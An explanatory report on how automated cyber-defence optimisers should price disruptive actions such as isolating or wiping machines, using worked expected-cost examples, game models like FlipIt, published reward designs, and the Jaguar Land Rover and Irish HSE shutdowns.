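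Some actions cannot be undone. Suppose wiping a machine would destroy data worth 60, and leaving an attacker on it would eventually cost 100. A defender that had to choose at once should wipe the machine if $b$, its estimated probability of a compromise, was above 60%. Now suppose a one-step scan would show whether the machine was compromised, and an attacker would do 10 points of damage during that step. Waiting for the scan, and wiping only if it finds an attacker, has an expected cost of $b \times (10 + 60) = 70b$. Wiping immediately is better only when $70b$ is greater than 60, so $b$ must be above about 86%.

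The defender could also isolate the machine during the scan, at a cost of 5. The total expected cost is then $5 + 60b$. The best policy is to leave the machine connected during the scan if the belief is below 50%, isolate it if the belief is between 50% and 92%, and wipe it immediately if the belief is above 92%. A temporary action is therefore useful even when the defender is fairly confident, because it limits the damage while keeping the data.

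An optimiser that plans several steps ahead can account for the value of waiting without a special price for irreversible actions, provided the simulator includes the scan. If the optimiser considers only the current step, the designer has to add that value to the price of wiping.

### Costs that arrive after the scoring ends

Suppose an attack is about to cause a loss of 100. Blocking a service would prevent the loss but take the service offline for 50 steps, at an operating cost of 5 per step. The outage would cost 250, so the block is not worthwhile. Whether the optimiser rejects the block depends on how much of the outage cost the objective includes.

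| What the objective counts | Cost of the outage | Does blocking score better? |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 steps, without discounting | 250 | No |
| All 50 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99 | 198 | No |
| All 50 steps, with a discount factor of 0.9 | 50 | Yes |
| Only the 15 steps left in the episode | 75 | Yes |

Blocking brings its benefit at once and most of its cost later, so a low discount factor favours it, even though low discount factors usually favour waiting. Step length also matters, because with a discount factor of 0.99 a cost loses half its weight after about 69 steps. That is about 35 minutes with 30-second steps but nearly six hours with five-minute steps.

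A fixed episode can make the same defender behave differently as the end approaches. It would leave the service running with 50 steps left but block it with fewer than 20 left, because the episode would end before the disruption added up to 100 points. It might also leave an intruder alone near the end if most of the damage would come after the episode. Hicks and colleagues warn that fixed episodes favour short-term gains and prevent the defender from learning about later effects. They recommend open-ended problems where attackers may stay in a network for months or years, and give Hammar and Stadler's stopping model as an example.

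That model has no fixed deadline, but the episode ends when the defender blocks the gateway, so a justified block earns the same 100 points whether the gateway stays closed for a minute or a week. A designer could correct this by adding a penalty for the expected remainder of the outage when the episode ends. In the example with 15 steps left, a final penalty of 175 would bring the total penalty back to 250.

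### Changing the weight on disruption as an attack advances

Some designers vary the price of an intervention with the progress of the attack. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepStage*, trained a defender against advanced persistent threats, which are long, stealthy attacks that unfold in stages. Every five minutes, the system uses records from the network to estimate which stage the attack has reached. It then chooses from 29 actions, ranging from ordinary monitoring to isolating a machine or restoring it from a snapshot. The reward is

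$$R = \alpha_k R_{\text{security}} - \beta_k \lambda C(a),$$

where $k$ is the stage and $C(a)$ is the listed cost of the action. The security score is 1 if the attacker falls back to an earlier stage, 0.5 if it stays at the same one and 0 if it advances. The constant $\lambda$ is 0.1. The weights $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ set the importance of security and operating cost at each stage.

Phan and colleagues explain that $\alpha_k$ typically rises in later stages, while $\beta_k$ falls to allow more disruptive containment. Raising $\alpha_k$ makes sense if later stages threaten greater losses. But an hour without the file server disrupts its users' work just as much whether the attacker is scanning the network or stealing data. Also lowering $\beta_k$, the price of that disruption, would count the greater danger twice.

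Suppose isolating a machine has an operating cost of 5 and the loss from an attack rises from 100 to 400 as the attack advances. The risk threshold for isolation falls from 5% to 1.25% without any change in price. If the designer also halves the price, it falls to about 0.6%. The defender would then isolate a machine with a 1% risk, at a cost of 5, to prevent an expected loss of 4.

A lower price is justified if the operating cost has fallen, for example because the attack has already taken the service offline. The price should then depend on the state of the service rather than the stage of the attack, since the same stage can leave one server working and another unusable. An optimiser that looks ahead may not need higher security weights. If data theft causes a loss of 400 and an early intrusion has a 20% chance of leading to it, stopping the intrusion already has an expected benefit of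 80 without any extra weight.

The published weights also contradict the explanation, because $\beta_k$ rises almost in step with $\alpha_k$. The last column of the table, derived from the reward at a single step, shows how much isolating a machine (listed cost 0.80) must raise the chance of driving the attacker back rather than holding it in place.

| Stage | $\alpha_k$ | $\beta_k$ | Increase needed (percentage points) |
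|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Reconnaissance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Initial compromise | 0.8 | 0.7 | 14 |
| Privilege escalation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 16 |
| Movement between machines | 1.3 | 1.3 | 16 |
| Remote control by the attacker | 1.5 | 1.6 | 17 |
| Data theft | 2.0 | 2.0 | 16 |

Once an attack has begun, the trade-off at each step is almost constant. Before an attack, no action is penalised, even though isolating a machine does the least good then. Phan and colleagues restrict the defender to ordinary monitoring when it detects no attack, but this does not help when it mistakes normal activity for an attack. If the weights depend on the true attack stage during training, as the security score does, the defender is not penalised for such mistakes.

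The formula, taken literally, also gives more points for holding an attacker at the data-theft stage than for keeping the network clean. Before action costs, the defender earns $0.5 \times 2.0 = 1$ point per step in the first case and $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ in the second. The results suggest the trained defender did not exploit this. On a test network of six machines, it kept the attacker from reaching critical stages, such as remote control or data theft, in 84.7% of attacks. A version with both weights set to 1 at every stage did so in 76.7%.

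That comparison changes both weights at once, so it cannot show whether the penalty for disruption should be lower in later stages. With both weights at 1, the increase needed to justify isolation is 16 points in every stage, almost the same as in the table. The improvement may instead come from later stages counting for more when the optimiser adds up rewards over the whole attack.

DeepStage also charges for isolating a machine only once, however long the isolation lasts. Isolating the machine costs 0.80, and reconnecting it costs another 0.20. Leaving it offline until the end of an episode, which can last more than eight hours, therefore costs less than reconnecting it after five minutes. Phan and colleagues report that their defender achieved more security than the version with equal weights for the same total action cost. That total is the sum of the actions' listed costs, so it does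 not measure how long either defender kept machines offline.

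## Pricing actions when the attacker responds

Most of the defenders described so far faced an attacker that followed a script. A real attacker can study the defender's behaviour and adapt, so the price of a defensive action can affect both sides. Game theorists deal with this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own policy.

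### FlipIt: paying to retake a machine

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) reduces the problem to a game over a single machine. The defender and the attacker can each make a move at any time, at a cost, to take control of the machine. For example, the defender might restore the machine, and the attacker might trick someone into opening an infected attachment. Neither player sees the other's moves, and each learns who was in control only by making a move. A player's payoff is the fraction of time it controls the machine minus the average cost of its moves per unit of time.

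Suppose both sides move at regular intervals, each from a random starting time. The defender makes $\alpha_0$ moves a day at a cost of $k_0$ each, and the attacker makes $\alpha_1$ at a cost of $k_1$. A cost of 1 equals the value of controlling the machine for a day. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, the attacker moves in a fraction $\alpha_1/\alpha_0$ of the gaps between restorations. On average it does so halfway through the gap and keeps control for the other half. The attacker therefore controls the machine for $\alpha_1/(2\alpha_0)$ of the time, and the payoffs are

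$$\beta_0 = 1 - \frac{\alpha_1}{2\alpha_0} - k_0\alpha_0, \qquad \beta_1 = \alpha_1\left(\frac{1}{2\alpha_0} - k_1\right).$$

If the bracket in $\beta_1$ is positive, the attacker gains by attacking more often. If it is negative, the attacker does best to give up. A steady rate of attack therefore requires the bracket to be zero, which gives $\alpha_0 = 1/(2k_1)$. The slope of the defender's payoff as it moves faster is

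$$\frac{\partial \beta_0}{\partial \alpha_0} = \frac{\alpha_1}{2\alpha_0^2} - k_0.$$

At the defender's best rate the slope is zero, so $\alpha_1 = 2k_0\alpha_0^2 = k_0/(2k_1^2)$. These formulas apply when the defender's moves cost less than the attacker's.

With $k_0 = 1$ and $k_1 = 2$, the defender's rate is 0.25 and the attacker's is 0.125. The defender restores the machine every four days and the attacker strikes every eight. The payoffs are

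$$\beta_0 = 1 - \frac{0.125}{0.5} - 0.25 = 0.5, \qquad \beta_1 = 0.125\,(2 - 2) = 0.$$

The attacker controls the machine a quarter of the time, but its attacks cost as much as it gains from that control. This agrees with the theorem by van Dijk and colleagues, which gives the side with the lower cost per move a payoff of one minus the ratio of the lower cost to the higher, and gives the other side zero.

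### How the defender's cost changes the attacker's behaviour

The defender's equilibrium rate, $1/(2k_1)$, depends on the attacker's cost, $k_1$, and not on the defender's own cost. The table compares this rate with the defender's best rate against an attacker that always moves 0.125 times a day, with the attacker's cost fixed at 2 throughout.

| Cost of a restoration | Best rate against the fixed attacker | Defender's equilibrium rate | Attacker's equilibrium rate | Defender's equilibrium payoff |
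|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0 |

Raising the cost from 0.25 to 1 halves the rate of restoration against the fixed attacker. When the attacker responds, the defender still restores the machine every four days, but the attacker strikes four times as often. In the last row, the defender's moves cost more than the attacker's, so the defender now has the payoff of zero.

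The defender can do better by committing to a schedule. If it restores the machine slightly more often than every four days, the attacker loses money on every attack and gives up. The defender's payoff is then almost 0.75, compared with 0.5 in the equilibrium. But once the attacker has gone, the defender is tempted to save money by restoring less often, so the commitment works only if the attacker believes the defender will keep to the schedule. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) studies a related game in which the defender announces its strategy first. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest using virtual machines to make frequent restoration affordable, since replacing one with a clean copy is much easier than rebuilding a physical computer.

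The equilibrium also depends on how much the attacker values control. *Flip the Cloud* (2015) accounts for this by dividing each side's move cost by the value that side places on control. If the machine in the worked example were worth four times as much to the attacker, the attacker's cost of 2 would act like a cost of 0.5, which is below the defender's cost of 1, and the defender's payoff would fall to zero. If control were worth nothing to the attacker, neither side would move.

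Regular intervals are a simplification. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which adds insiders to the game, still uses them because they resemble routine security checks and keep the payoffs simple. But an attacker that learns when the defender last moved can strike just after each restoration and hold the machine most of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues show that a defender can remove this advantage by drawing its intervals at random from an exponential distribution, because the time since the last restoration then doesn't help the attacker predict the next one.

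### When moves are free

When $k_0$ is zero, the slope of the defender's payoff is $\alpha_1/(2\alpha_0^2)$. This is positive at every rate as long as the attacker moves at all, so the defender always gains by restoring the machine more often. Against an attacker that strikes every eight days, the payoff is 0.75 at one restoration every four days, 0.94 at one a day and 0.994 at ten a day. There is no best rate, because the payoff keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it.

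If the attacker gives up, the defender's payoff is 1 however often the defender restores the machine. Restoring it every four days therefore scores the same as restoring it every minute, although few people could use a machine that was wiped every minute. If the real operating cost of a restoration is 1, ten restorations a day lower the payoff from 0.994 to about −9.

Van Dijk and colleagues point out that with a move cost of 1, a player never gains by moving twice within one unit of time, because control for that long is worth only 1. A price therefore enforces a minimum gap between moves. Without a price, a designer would have to impose the gap directly. They suggest budgets and compulsory waiting periods as extensions of the game.

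### When the attacker wants the shutdown

In FlipIt, the attacker gains from controlling the machine and gets nothing from the defender's spending. But some attackers want the disruption itself, and they can cause an outage without breaking in if a false alarm is enough to make the defender isolate a machine.

Network Computing describes how an attacker could exploit systems that automatically block the source of suspicious traffic. The attacker could send several thousand packets with forged return addresses, covering every address that the internet provider AOL owned, and the system would then shut out AOL's customers. Chris Travers (2003), in *Re: Active response... some thoughts*, raised the same risk on a mailing list for intrusion-detection specialists, and came to favour systems that only report attacks. Another participant, who signed as pete, asked whether a service is worth more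 or less than its security.

Attackers can produce false alarms with very few resources. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) describes an FBI warning in March 2001 about Stick, a tool that floods a detection system with bogus alerts until its operator can no longer receive the real ones. According to *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013), Stick and a similar tool called Snot take their attack patterns from Snort's public rules. Such a flood hides real attacks from a human operator, and if the system isolates machines automatically, it could also take healthy ones offline. The 2013 paper proposes a way of limiting alerts that forces the attacker to use more resources as the flood grows.

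Forged alarms also make genuine ones less informative. In the four-machine office, an alarm raised the chance that the attacker controlled the file server from 10% to 64%. If the attacker can trigger alarms on clean machines as often as they sound on compromised ones, the chance stays at 10% after an alarm. A defender trained on the old alarm rates would still calculate 64%. If isolating the server costs 50 and a compromise costs 100, isolation is worthwhile only when the chance of compromise exceeds 50%, so this defender would isolate a server that it should leave running.

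### A game in which no fixed rule is safe

Suppose an alarm sounds on the file server, and the attacker has caused it either by breaking in or by faking the signs of a break-in. Isolating the server interrupts service, which causes a loss of 40. If the intrusion is real, isolation also exposes the attacker's methods, which reduces losses from later attacks by 25 and brings the net loss to 15. Leaving the server connected causes a loss of 100 if the intrusion is real and no loss if it is faked.

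| Defender | Real intrusion | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Isolates | 15 | 40 |
| Stays connected | 100 | 0 |

In this example, the attacker is a saboteur whose gain equals the defender's loss, and it loses nothing by launching either kind of attack. If the defender always isolates, the saboteur sends only false alarms, and the defender loses 40 each time. If the defender never isolates, the saboteur breaks in, and the defender loses 100. The saboteur can therefore choose its attack to suit any fixed rule.

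The defender can do better by isolating at random, with probability $q$. Its expected loss is $15q + 100(1-q) = 100 - 85q$ against a real intrusion and $40q$ against a false alarm. The two are equal when

$$100 - 85q = 40q, \quad \text{so} \quad q = 0.8.$$

The defender then loses 32 on average whichever attack the saboteur chooses. The saboteur also has to randomise. If a fraction $p$ of its alarms are real, the defender loses $40 - 25p$ on average by isolating and $100p$ by staying connected. These are equal at $p = 0.32$, the threshold above which the defender does better to isolate.

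As in FlipIt, the operating cost changes the attacker's behaviour but not the defender's. If an outage costs 60 instead of 40, the defender still isolates 80% of the time, but 48% of alarms are now real and the average loss rises to 48.

If the objective omits the loss from the outage, isolation counts as a gain of 25 against a real intrusion and makes no difference against a false alarm. Always isolating therefore scores at least as well as any other policy. The saboteur can exploit this policy by raising only false alarms, and the real loss is then 40 per alarm instead of 32.

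Managers may dislike a rule that leaves one alarm in five to chance. A quick test that always distinguished real intrusions from false alarms would be more useful. With it, the defender would isolate only when the intrusion was real, so the saboteur could inflict a loss of at most 15. The test would therefore be worth up to 17 per alarm.

### Thieves, saboteurs and zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, each side gains whatever the other loses. The file-server game is zero-sum because the attacker is a saboteur, who gains when the defender loses use of the server. It would not be zero-sum if the attacker were a thief who wanted only the data, because the thief would gain nothing when the defender isolated the server.

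| Outcome | Defender's loss | Saboteur's gain | Thief's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolates, real intrusion | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Isolates, false alarm | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Stays connected, real intrusion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stays connected, false alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The thief gains nothing from false alarms. If the defender follows the policy designed for the saboteur, the thief has a 20% chance of stealing data worth 100, so breaking in is worthwhile if it costs less than 20. The defender then loses 32 on average. Always isolating would reduce that loss to 15 and leave the thief with nothing to steal, which might deter it. A zero-sum model treats every outage as a gain for the attacker, so it makes the defender too reluctant to isolate when the attacker is a thief.

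The zero-sum policy limits the average loss to 32 whatever the attacker wants, because the calculation uses only the defender's losses. This is a good reason to use it when the attacker's motive is unknown. But if thieves always break in, isolating every time is better on average when more than 32% of attackers are thieves.

*Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* distinguishes an "attrition" adversary, which wants to stop a system from working, from a "nuisance" adversary, which keeps setting off alarms to discredit the system. The nuisance adversary may hope that administrators will start ignoring alarms before a more serious attack. It gains when the defender stops responding, which a model of a single alarm would not capture.

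*QFlip* (2019), which applies reinforcement learning to FlipIt, notes that the game is not zero-sum. In the worked example, the machine is worth 1 but the payoffs add up to 0.5, because the two sides spend the other half on moves and neither gains from what the other spends. By contrast, *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) models a contest for control across a network of nodes as a zero-sum game.

### Published models with prices for both sides

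Researchers model differently whether the attacker benefits from the defender's costs. Hammar and Stadler used a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, in their work on adaptive attackers and again in a model of larger networks (*Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition*, 2023). Shahid, Ishum and colleagues gave each side its own list of prices in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (2025).

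| Model | The defender pays for | The attacker pays for | Does the attacker gain from the defender's costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlipIt | Each move | Each move | No |
| Hammar and Stadler, adaptive attacker | Intrusions, and responses when there is none | Being caught | Yes |
| Hammar and Stadler, larger networks | Intrusions, lost service and defensive actions | Nothing directly | Yes |
| Shahid and colleagues | Defensive actions and blocked legitimate requests | Attack actions and falling into traps | Unclear |

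In the game with an adaptive attacker, the defender has seven responses and must again use them in a fixed order. The penalty for responding when there is no intrusion is a fixed amount divided by the number of responses left. Mistakenly blocking the gateway, the last response, therefore carries seven times the penalty of mistakenly revoking certificates, the first. The attacker chooses when to start and stop an intrusion and sees both the alerts and the defender's actions.

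The attacker gains if the defender responds when there is no intrusion, but it cannot fake alerts, so the game rules out the forged-packet attack. Before an intrusion, the number of alerts depends only on ordinary activity, so the attacker can only wait for the defender to make a mistake. The attacker's best opportunity comes when the defender believes there is about a 25% chance of an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler suggest that the defender is then uncertain but unlikely to use up all its responses before the attack begins.

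Both sides learned to randomise, as the theory predicts. On the emulated network, intrusions lasted two steps on average against the trained defender and three against a rule based on Snort. They averaged close to zero steps against a defender that responded to every alert, because it tended to use all its responses, including blocking the gateway, before any intrusion began. That defender also blocked the most legitimate traffic. The trained defender blocked slightly more legitimate traffic than the Snort rule but stopped the most attack traffic. The scores of the fixed rules fell as the attacker learned to exploit them, while the trained defender's score improved.

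The model of larger networks gives the defender more disruptive options, such as shutting down individual nodes. At each step, the objective adds up, over all the nodes,

$$\eta\,u_i - v_i - c(a_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the value of the service at node $i$, $v_i$ is 1 if the attacker controls the node, $c(a_i)$ is a fee for the defender's action and $\eta$ is the weight on service. The value of a node's service depends on how many working nodes there are in the branch that starts from it, so a node near the gateway can count for more than one at the edge. Every defensive action removes the attacker from the node. If $\eta$ and the fee were both zero, the defender could get a perfect score by acting on every node at every step.

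Hammar and Stadler report that splitting this game into smaller ones let them find strategies close to an equilibrium, and that their method significantly outperformed a leading algorithm on a realistic network. But the defender prepares for the attacker that would harm it most, so the model treats lost service as the attacker's gain even when the attacker's aim is theft.

Shahid and colleagues simulated a computer with 10 to 15 ports, the numbered entry points for network services. The attacker earns 100 for a successful break-in and loses 80 for falling into a trap, 8 for changing its address and 0.125 for a scan. The defender earns 100 for a successful defence and loses 40 for closing a port, 12 for limiting a port's traffic, 8 for blocking a legitimate request and 4 for setting a trap. The penalty for closing a port therefore equals the penalty for blocking five legitimate requests. The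 simulation generates 50 to 70 legitimate requests per action, or about five per port if spread evenly. Unless the defender is also penalised for each request that a closed port turns away, the penalty for closing it covers the requests lost during about one action, however long the port stays closed.

The paper states that the attacker's reward is always the opposite of the defender's, but its price lists do not fit that rule. The defender loses 40 when it closes a port, and nothing in the attacker's list gives the attacker 40. If the program follows the rule, the attacker is a saboteur that gains 40 whenever the defender closes a port, but if the program follows the lists, the attacker does not get that 40 and is closer to a thief.

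In extended training, the defender averaged about 30 to 40 points, and the attacker never held a lasting advantage. The prices may partly explain this, since setting a trap takes 4 points from the defender, while a successful trap takes 80 from the attacker. Shahid and colleagues did not compare the two versions of the attacker's reward, so their results do not show whether an attacker rewarded for closed ports would learn to provoke the defender into closing them.

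## Financial, societal and ethical costs of interrupting a service

Andrew and colleagues wrote that interventions typically have a large "financial, societal, ethical or other cost". Their two fixed fees, for restoring and isolating a node, cannot distinguish between these kinds of cost. A company can estimate the financial part from its own records. The rest falls mostly on people outside the company, and some of it may be impossible to quantify.

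### Damage costs and response costs

*Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) compared an attack's damage with the cost of responding to it by giving each type of attack two relative scores.

| Attack | Damage cost | Response cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of a machine, gained from outside | 100 | 60 |
| Full control, gained by someone already logged in | 100 | 40 |
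| Ordinary user access, gained in several stages | 50 | 40 |
| Ordinary user access, gained in one event | 50 | 20 |
| Flooding a service with traffic | 30 | 15 |
| Crashing a service | 30 | 10 |
| Slow, stealthy scan | 2 | 7 |
| Fast scan | 2 | 5 |

The system multiplies both scores by the importance of the target, which is 5 for a firewall, 4 for a mail or web server, 2 for a Unix workstation and 1 for a Windows one. It responds if the damage cost is at least as high as the response cost, and otherwise only logs the event. It therefore only logs scans and responds to everything else. Since both scores have the same multiplier, the importance of the target doesn't affect the decision, and the system treats a scan of the firewall like a scan of a spare workstation.

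Lee and colleagues also set a penalty for acting on a false alarm. If the response cuts off a legitimate user, they suggest charging as much as for a denial-of-service attack on the same machine, because the user cannot tell the difference. For a web server, that penalty is 4 × 30 = 120. Suppose an alarm indicates that an outsider has taken full control of the server. Ignoring a real intrusion costs 400, responding to one costs 240, and responding to a false alarm costs 240 + 120 = 360. If $b$ is the probability that the alarm is real, responding is better when

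$$240b + 360(1-b) < 400b,$$

which means when $b$ is above 69%. The published rule compares only 400 with 240, so it responds however doubtful the alarm is. The penalty enters the final score but not the decision.

In a test on seven weeks of traffic from a simulated military network, the best detector using this rule had a total cost of 24,646. The same detector responding to every intrusion it found cost 27,105, never responding cost 38,256, and perfect detection with the rule would have cost 24,046. The 9% saving over responding every time is partly built in, because the same costs determined both when to respond and the final score. In the same test, the detector with the fewest errors did not have the lowest cost.

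### Services that depend on other services

A fixed score for each response leaves out the other services that stop working as a result. Toth and Kruegel criticised the response systems of their time as inflexible because they matched each attack to a response through a static table. *Cost evaluation for intrusion response using dependency graphs* (Kheir, Debar and colleagues, 2009) observes that harm to one service often spreads to the services that rely on it, so it models these dependencies as a graph and traces the effects through it. A follow-up, *A service dependency model for cost-sensitive intrusion response*, argues that existing ways of costing a response favoured availability over confidentiality and integrity. It also says that automatic response had remained secondary because nobody trusted it to change a running system.

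*Selection of Pareto-efficient response plans based on financial and operational assessments* (Motzek, Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues, 2017) describes a company in which machines support business functions, functions support processes, and processes support the company as a whole, and it attaches a probability to each of these links. In one example, staff have a 90% chance of losing access to customer data if the machine that displays it fails. An expert can check such a figure against experience by asking how often staff lost access during maintenance.

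When several supporting services fail at once, the model assumes that each can cause a failure independently:

$$P(\text{failure}) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i).$$

Suppose losing an order server stops dispatch with probability 0.9, and losing a label printer independently stops it with probability 0.5. If both are offline, the chance that dispatch fails is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%.

This formula is wrong for two servers that can each do the whole job, because losing one of them should do no harm. Motzek and colleagues offer an alternative formula for such cases but consider the first one often the safer assumption. It is safer only in that it avoids underestimating disruption. An objective that overestimates disruption makes the defender too slow to isolate a machine that has a working backup.

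The result is also only a probability. In this model, "impact" means that something is not operating as fully intended, so a slow website and a stopped factory both count. Someone still has to estimate what each failure would cost per hour.

### Return on response investment

Some models express everything in money and rank the possible responses by their return. The formula that Gonzalez-Granadillo, Ponchel and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Technical and Financial Impacts for Countermeasure Selection*, took as their starting point divides the net benefit of a response by its set-up costs plus its "collateral damages". If the defender does nothing, both the top and the bottom are zero, so the formula gives no answer for the one option that every response has to beat. The revised version avoids this by adding the annual value of the infrastructure, $AIV$, to the bottom line:

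$$RORI = \frac{ALE \times RM - ARC}{ARC + AIV} \times 100.$$

$ALE$ is the expected annual loss from the attack, $RM$ is the share of it that the response prevents, and $ARC$ is the annual cost of the response. The score for doing nothing is now zero.

The definition of $ARC$ changed between papers. In 2014 it included collateral damage, while the 2017 definition lists implementation, maintenance and other direct costs. Motzek and colleagues warn that the index leaves out self-inflicted harm, such as shutting down an essential control server to protect it. They measure that harm separately and look for plans on the Pareto front of the two assessments.

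An example shows how much the definition matters. Suppose the expected annual loss is £200,000 and the infrastructure is worth £500,000 a year. Isolation prevents 95% of the loss, and blocking only outside traffic prevents 70%. Each has direct costs of £5,000. Lost service adds £100,000 for isolation and £20,000 for blocking.

| Response | Return, direct costs only | Return, lost service included |
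|---|---|---|
| Isolate | 37% | 14% |
| Block outside traffic | 27% | 22% |

The ranking reverses once the cost of the response includes the lost service.

The money values can be rough. Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues convert verbal ratings into numbers. A "minor" loss of assets becomes \$1,000 and a "serious" one \$1,000,000, while a "low" likelihood means once a year and a "high" one means 12 times a year. To allow for uncertainty, they draw values from a range around each rating 250 times. They report that three to four hours of discussion, with simple simulations, are enough to estimate every quantity in the formula. But if an expert is unsure which of two ratings to choose, the figures behind them may differ many times over, and sampling around the wrong rating does not correct the error.

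### An estimate for one server

Suppose a wholesaler is considering whether to isolate its order server for eight hours. The figures below are invented, but a finance department could supply real ones.

| Part of the cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | 8 hours × £10,000 of orders × 60% never placed later × 30% margin | £14,400 |
| Idle staff | 8 hours × 25 people × £30 × half their time wasted | £3,000 |
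| Dependent service | 8 hours × 90% chance that the warehouse stops × £1,500 | £10,800 |
| Recovery | Technicians' time and overtime to clear the backlog | £2,700 |
| Total | | £30,900 |

The first line uses the profit margin because the firm does not have to buy or deliver goods it fails to sell. The warehouse figure must leave out profit on those orders, or the estimate will count that profit twice.

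The first three amounts grow with the length of the outage and total £3,525 an hour. Recovery is a one-off cost. If a compromise of the server would cost £400,000 and isolation would prevent it, isolation is worthwhile when the probability of compromise is above 30,900/400,000, or about 7.7%.

The least certain number is the share of customers who never come back with their order. If every customer came back, the total would fall to £16,500 and the threshold to 4.1%. If none did, they would rise to £40,500 and 10.1%. Either way, a defender would isolate the server at a 30% risk and not at a 1% risk, so the firm needs a better estimate of this share only when the risk is between 4.1% and 10.1%.

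Nothing in the table covers the shops that were waiting for deliveries.

### Jaguar Land Rover's shutdown

On 2 September 2025, Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker, announced that it had responded to a cyber incident by "proactively shutting down our systems". JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) reported no evidence at that stage of stolen customer data, but severe disruption to sales and production. In a second *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), on 23 September, JLR extended the production pause to 1 October while it investigated and planned the restart. Manufacturing resumed in phases from 8 October and returned to normal by mid-November.

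The company's results, from JLR (2025) for the first quarter shown and JLR (2026) for the second, give an idea of the scale.

| Quarter | Revenue | Change on a year earlier | Result before tax and exceptional items | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | £4.9bn | −24% | Loss of £485m | Profit of £398m |
| October to December 2025 | £4.5bn | −39% | Loss of £310m | Profit of £523m |

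Across the two quarters, JLR's result was about £1.7bn worse than a year earlier. JLR also recorded £196m of exceptional costs relating to the incident. But the £1.7bn includes the effects of US tariffs, a weaker Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models, and the published results do not break it down by cause.

JLR later recovered some of the sales lost during the stoppage because retailers had sold from stock while the order book grew, according to its *Annual Report 2026* (2026). Sales to retailers in January to March 2026 were 61% higher than in the previous quarter, but still 14.5% lower than a year earlier (JLR, 2026). A price based on production lost during the outage would therefore be too high, and one based on the whole year's fall in sales would include losses unrelated to the shutdown.

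Separating the losses caused by the attack from those caused by the precaution is harder still. JLR describes the shutdown as precautionary and says it "initiated" the stoppages, so its decision was their immediate cause, but some of the same output might have been lost anyway. The cost of the precaution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the systems had stayed on. If the attack alone would have stopped the factories for three weeks, the five-week pause added two weeks of stoppage, but if it would have stopped them for ten, the pause prevented five. JLR has published nothing that shows which case is closer to the truth.

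The answer also changes over time. On the first day, the company had to decide whether to stop an attack it did not yet understand. Three weeks later, it had to decide whether to reconnect systems that might still be unsafe. By then the evidence had changed, and so had the costs, because suppliers were running short of money.

Those suppliers had no say in the decision. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body that grades cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9bn and affected more than 5,000 organisations. According to DW, the centre attributed the vast majority of the financial impact to lost manufacturing output at JLR and its suppliers. Its range was £1.6bn to £2.1bn, though the figure could be higher depending on the state of the operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment (Wells, 2025). The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber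 attack revealed* adds that JLR would bear over half. That leaves less than £950m for everyone else, or less than £190,000 each on average. A loss of that size could be trivial for a large parts maker but could put a small one out of business.

By 25 September, JLR was working through a backlog of payments to suppliers. It later brought forward a £500m scheme that paid qualifying suppliers early, when JLR scheduled production. This helped suppliers that were short of cash but did not compensate them for parts JLR never ordered. JLR also secured a £1.5bn commercial loan guaranteed by UK Export Finance, a government body, so taxpayers took on some of the risk.

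### Costs that fall on the public

Economists call a cost that a decision imposes on outsiders an externality. In the threshold rule, a defender that looks only at its own accounts isolates a machine when the risk exceeds $c/L$, its own cost of isolation divided by its own loss from a compromise. Counting outsiders changes the rule to

$$p > \frac{c + c_{\text{ext}}}{L + L_{\text{ext}}},$$

where $c_{\text{ext}}$ is what isolation costs other people and $L_{\text{ext}}$ is what a compromise would cost them.

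With $c = 5$ and $L = 100$, the private threshold is 5%. If isolation costs outsiders another 5 and a compromise would cost them 20, the threshold rises to 8.3%. If the compromise would instead cost them 300, because the attack would spread to partner organisations, the threshold falls to 2.5%. Ignoring costs to outsiders can therefore make a defender too willing to disconnect or not willing enough.

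Early on 14 May 2021, ransomware from a criminal group called Conti began encrypting computers at the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs public healthcare in Ireland. In response, the HSE switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national health network. Staff immediately lost access to patient records, laboratory systems and payroll, and went back to pen and paper. Hospitals cancelled appointments, and radiotherapy centres interrupted courses of treatment.

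PwC's independent review for the HSE's board, published that December, traced the first infection to 18 March, when someone opened a malicious email attachment. The attackers had been inside for eight weeks. They handed over a decryption key on 20 May, but the HSE took until 21 September to decrypt all its servers and restore 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. Recovery took most of the time, an extreme version of the recovery charge in the wholesaler's estimate.

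These headline figures describe computers and do not show how many diagnoses came late or how much worse any patient's illness became as a result. That harm is difficult to measure even afterwards, because it is rarely possible to know how a patient would have done with a scan a month earlier. As at JLR, it is also unclear how much of the harm to attribute to the shutdown. Encrypted systems were unusable whatever the HSE did, but systems that the ransomware had not reached went offline because the HSE shut them down as a precaution, which may also have saved them.

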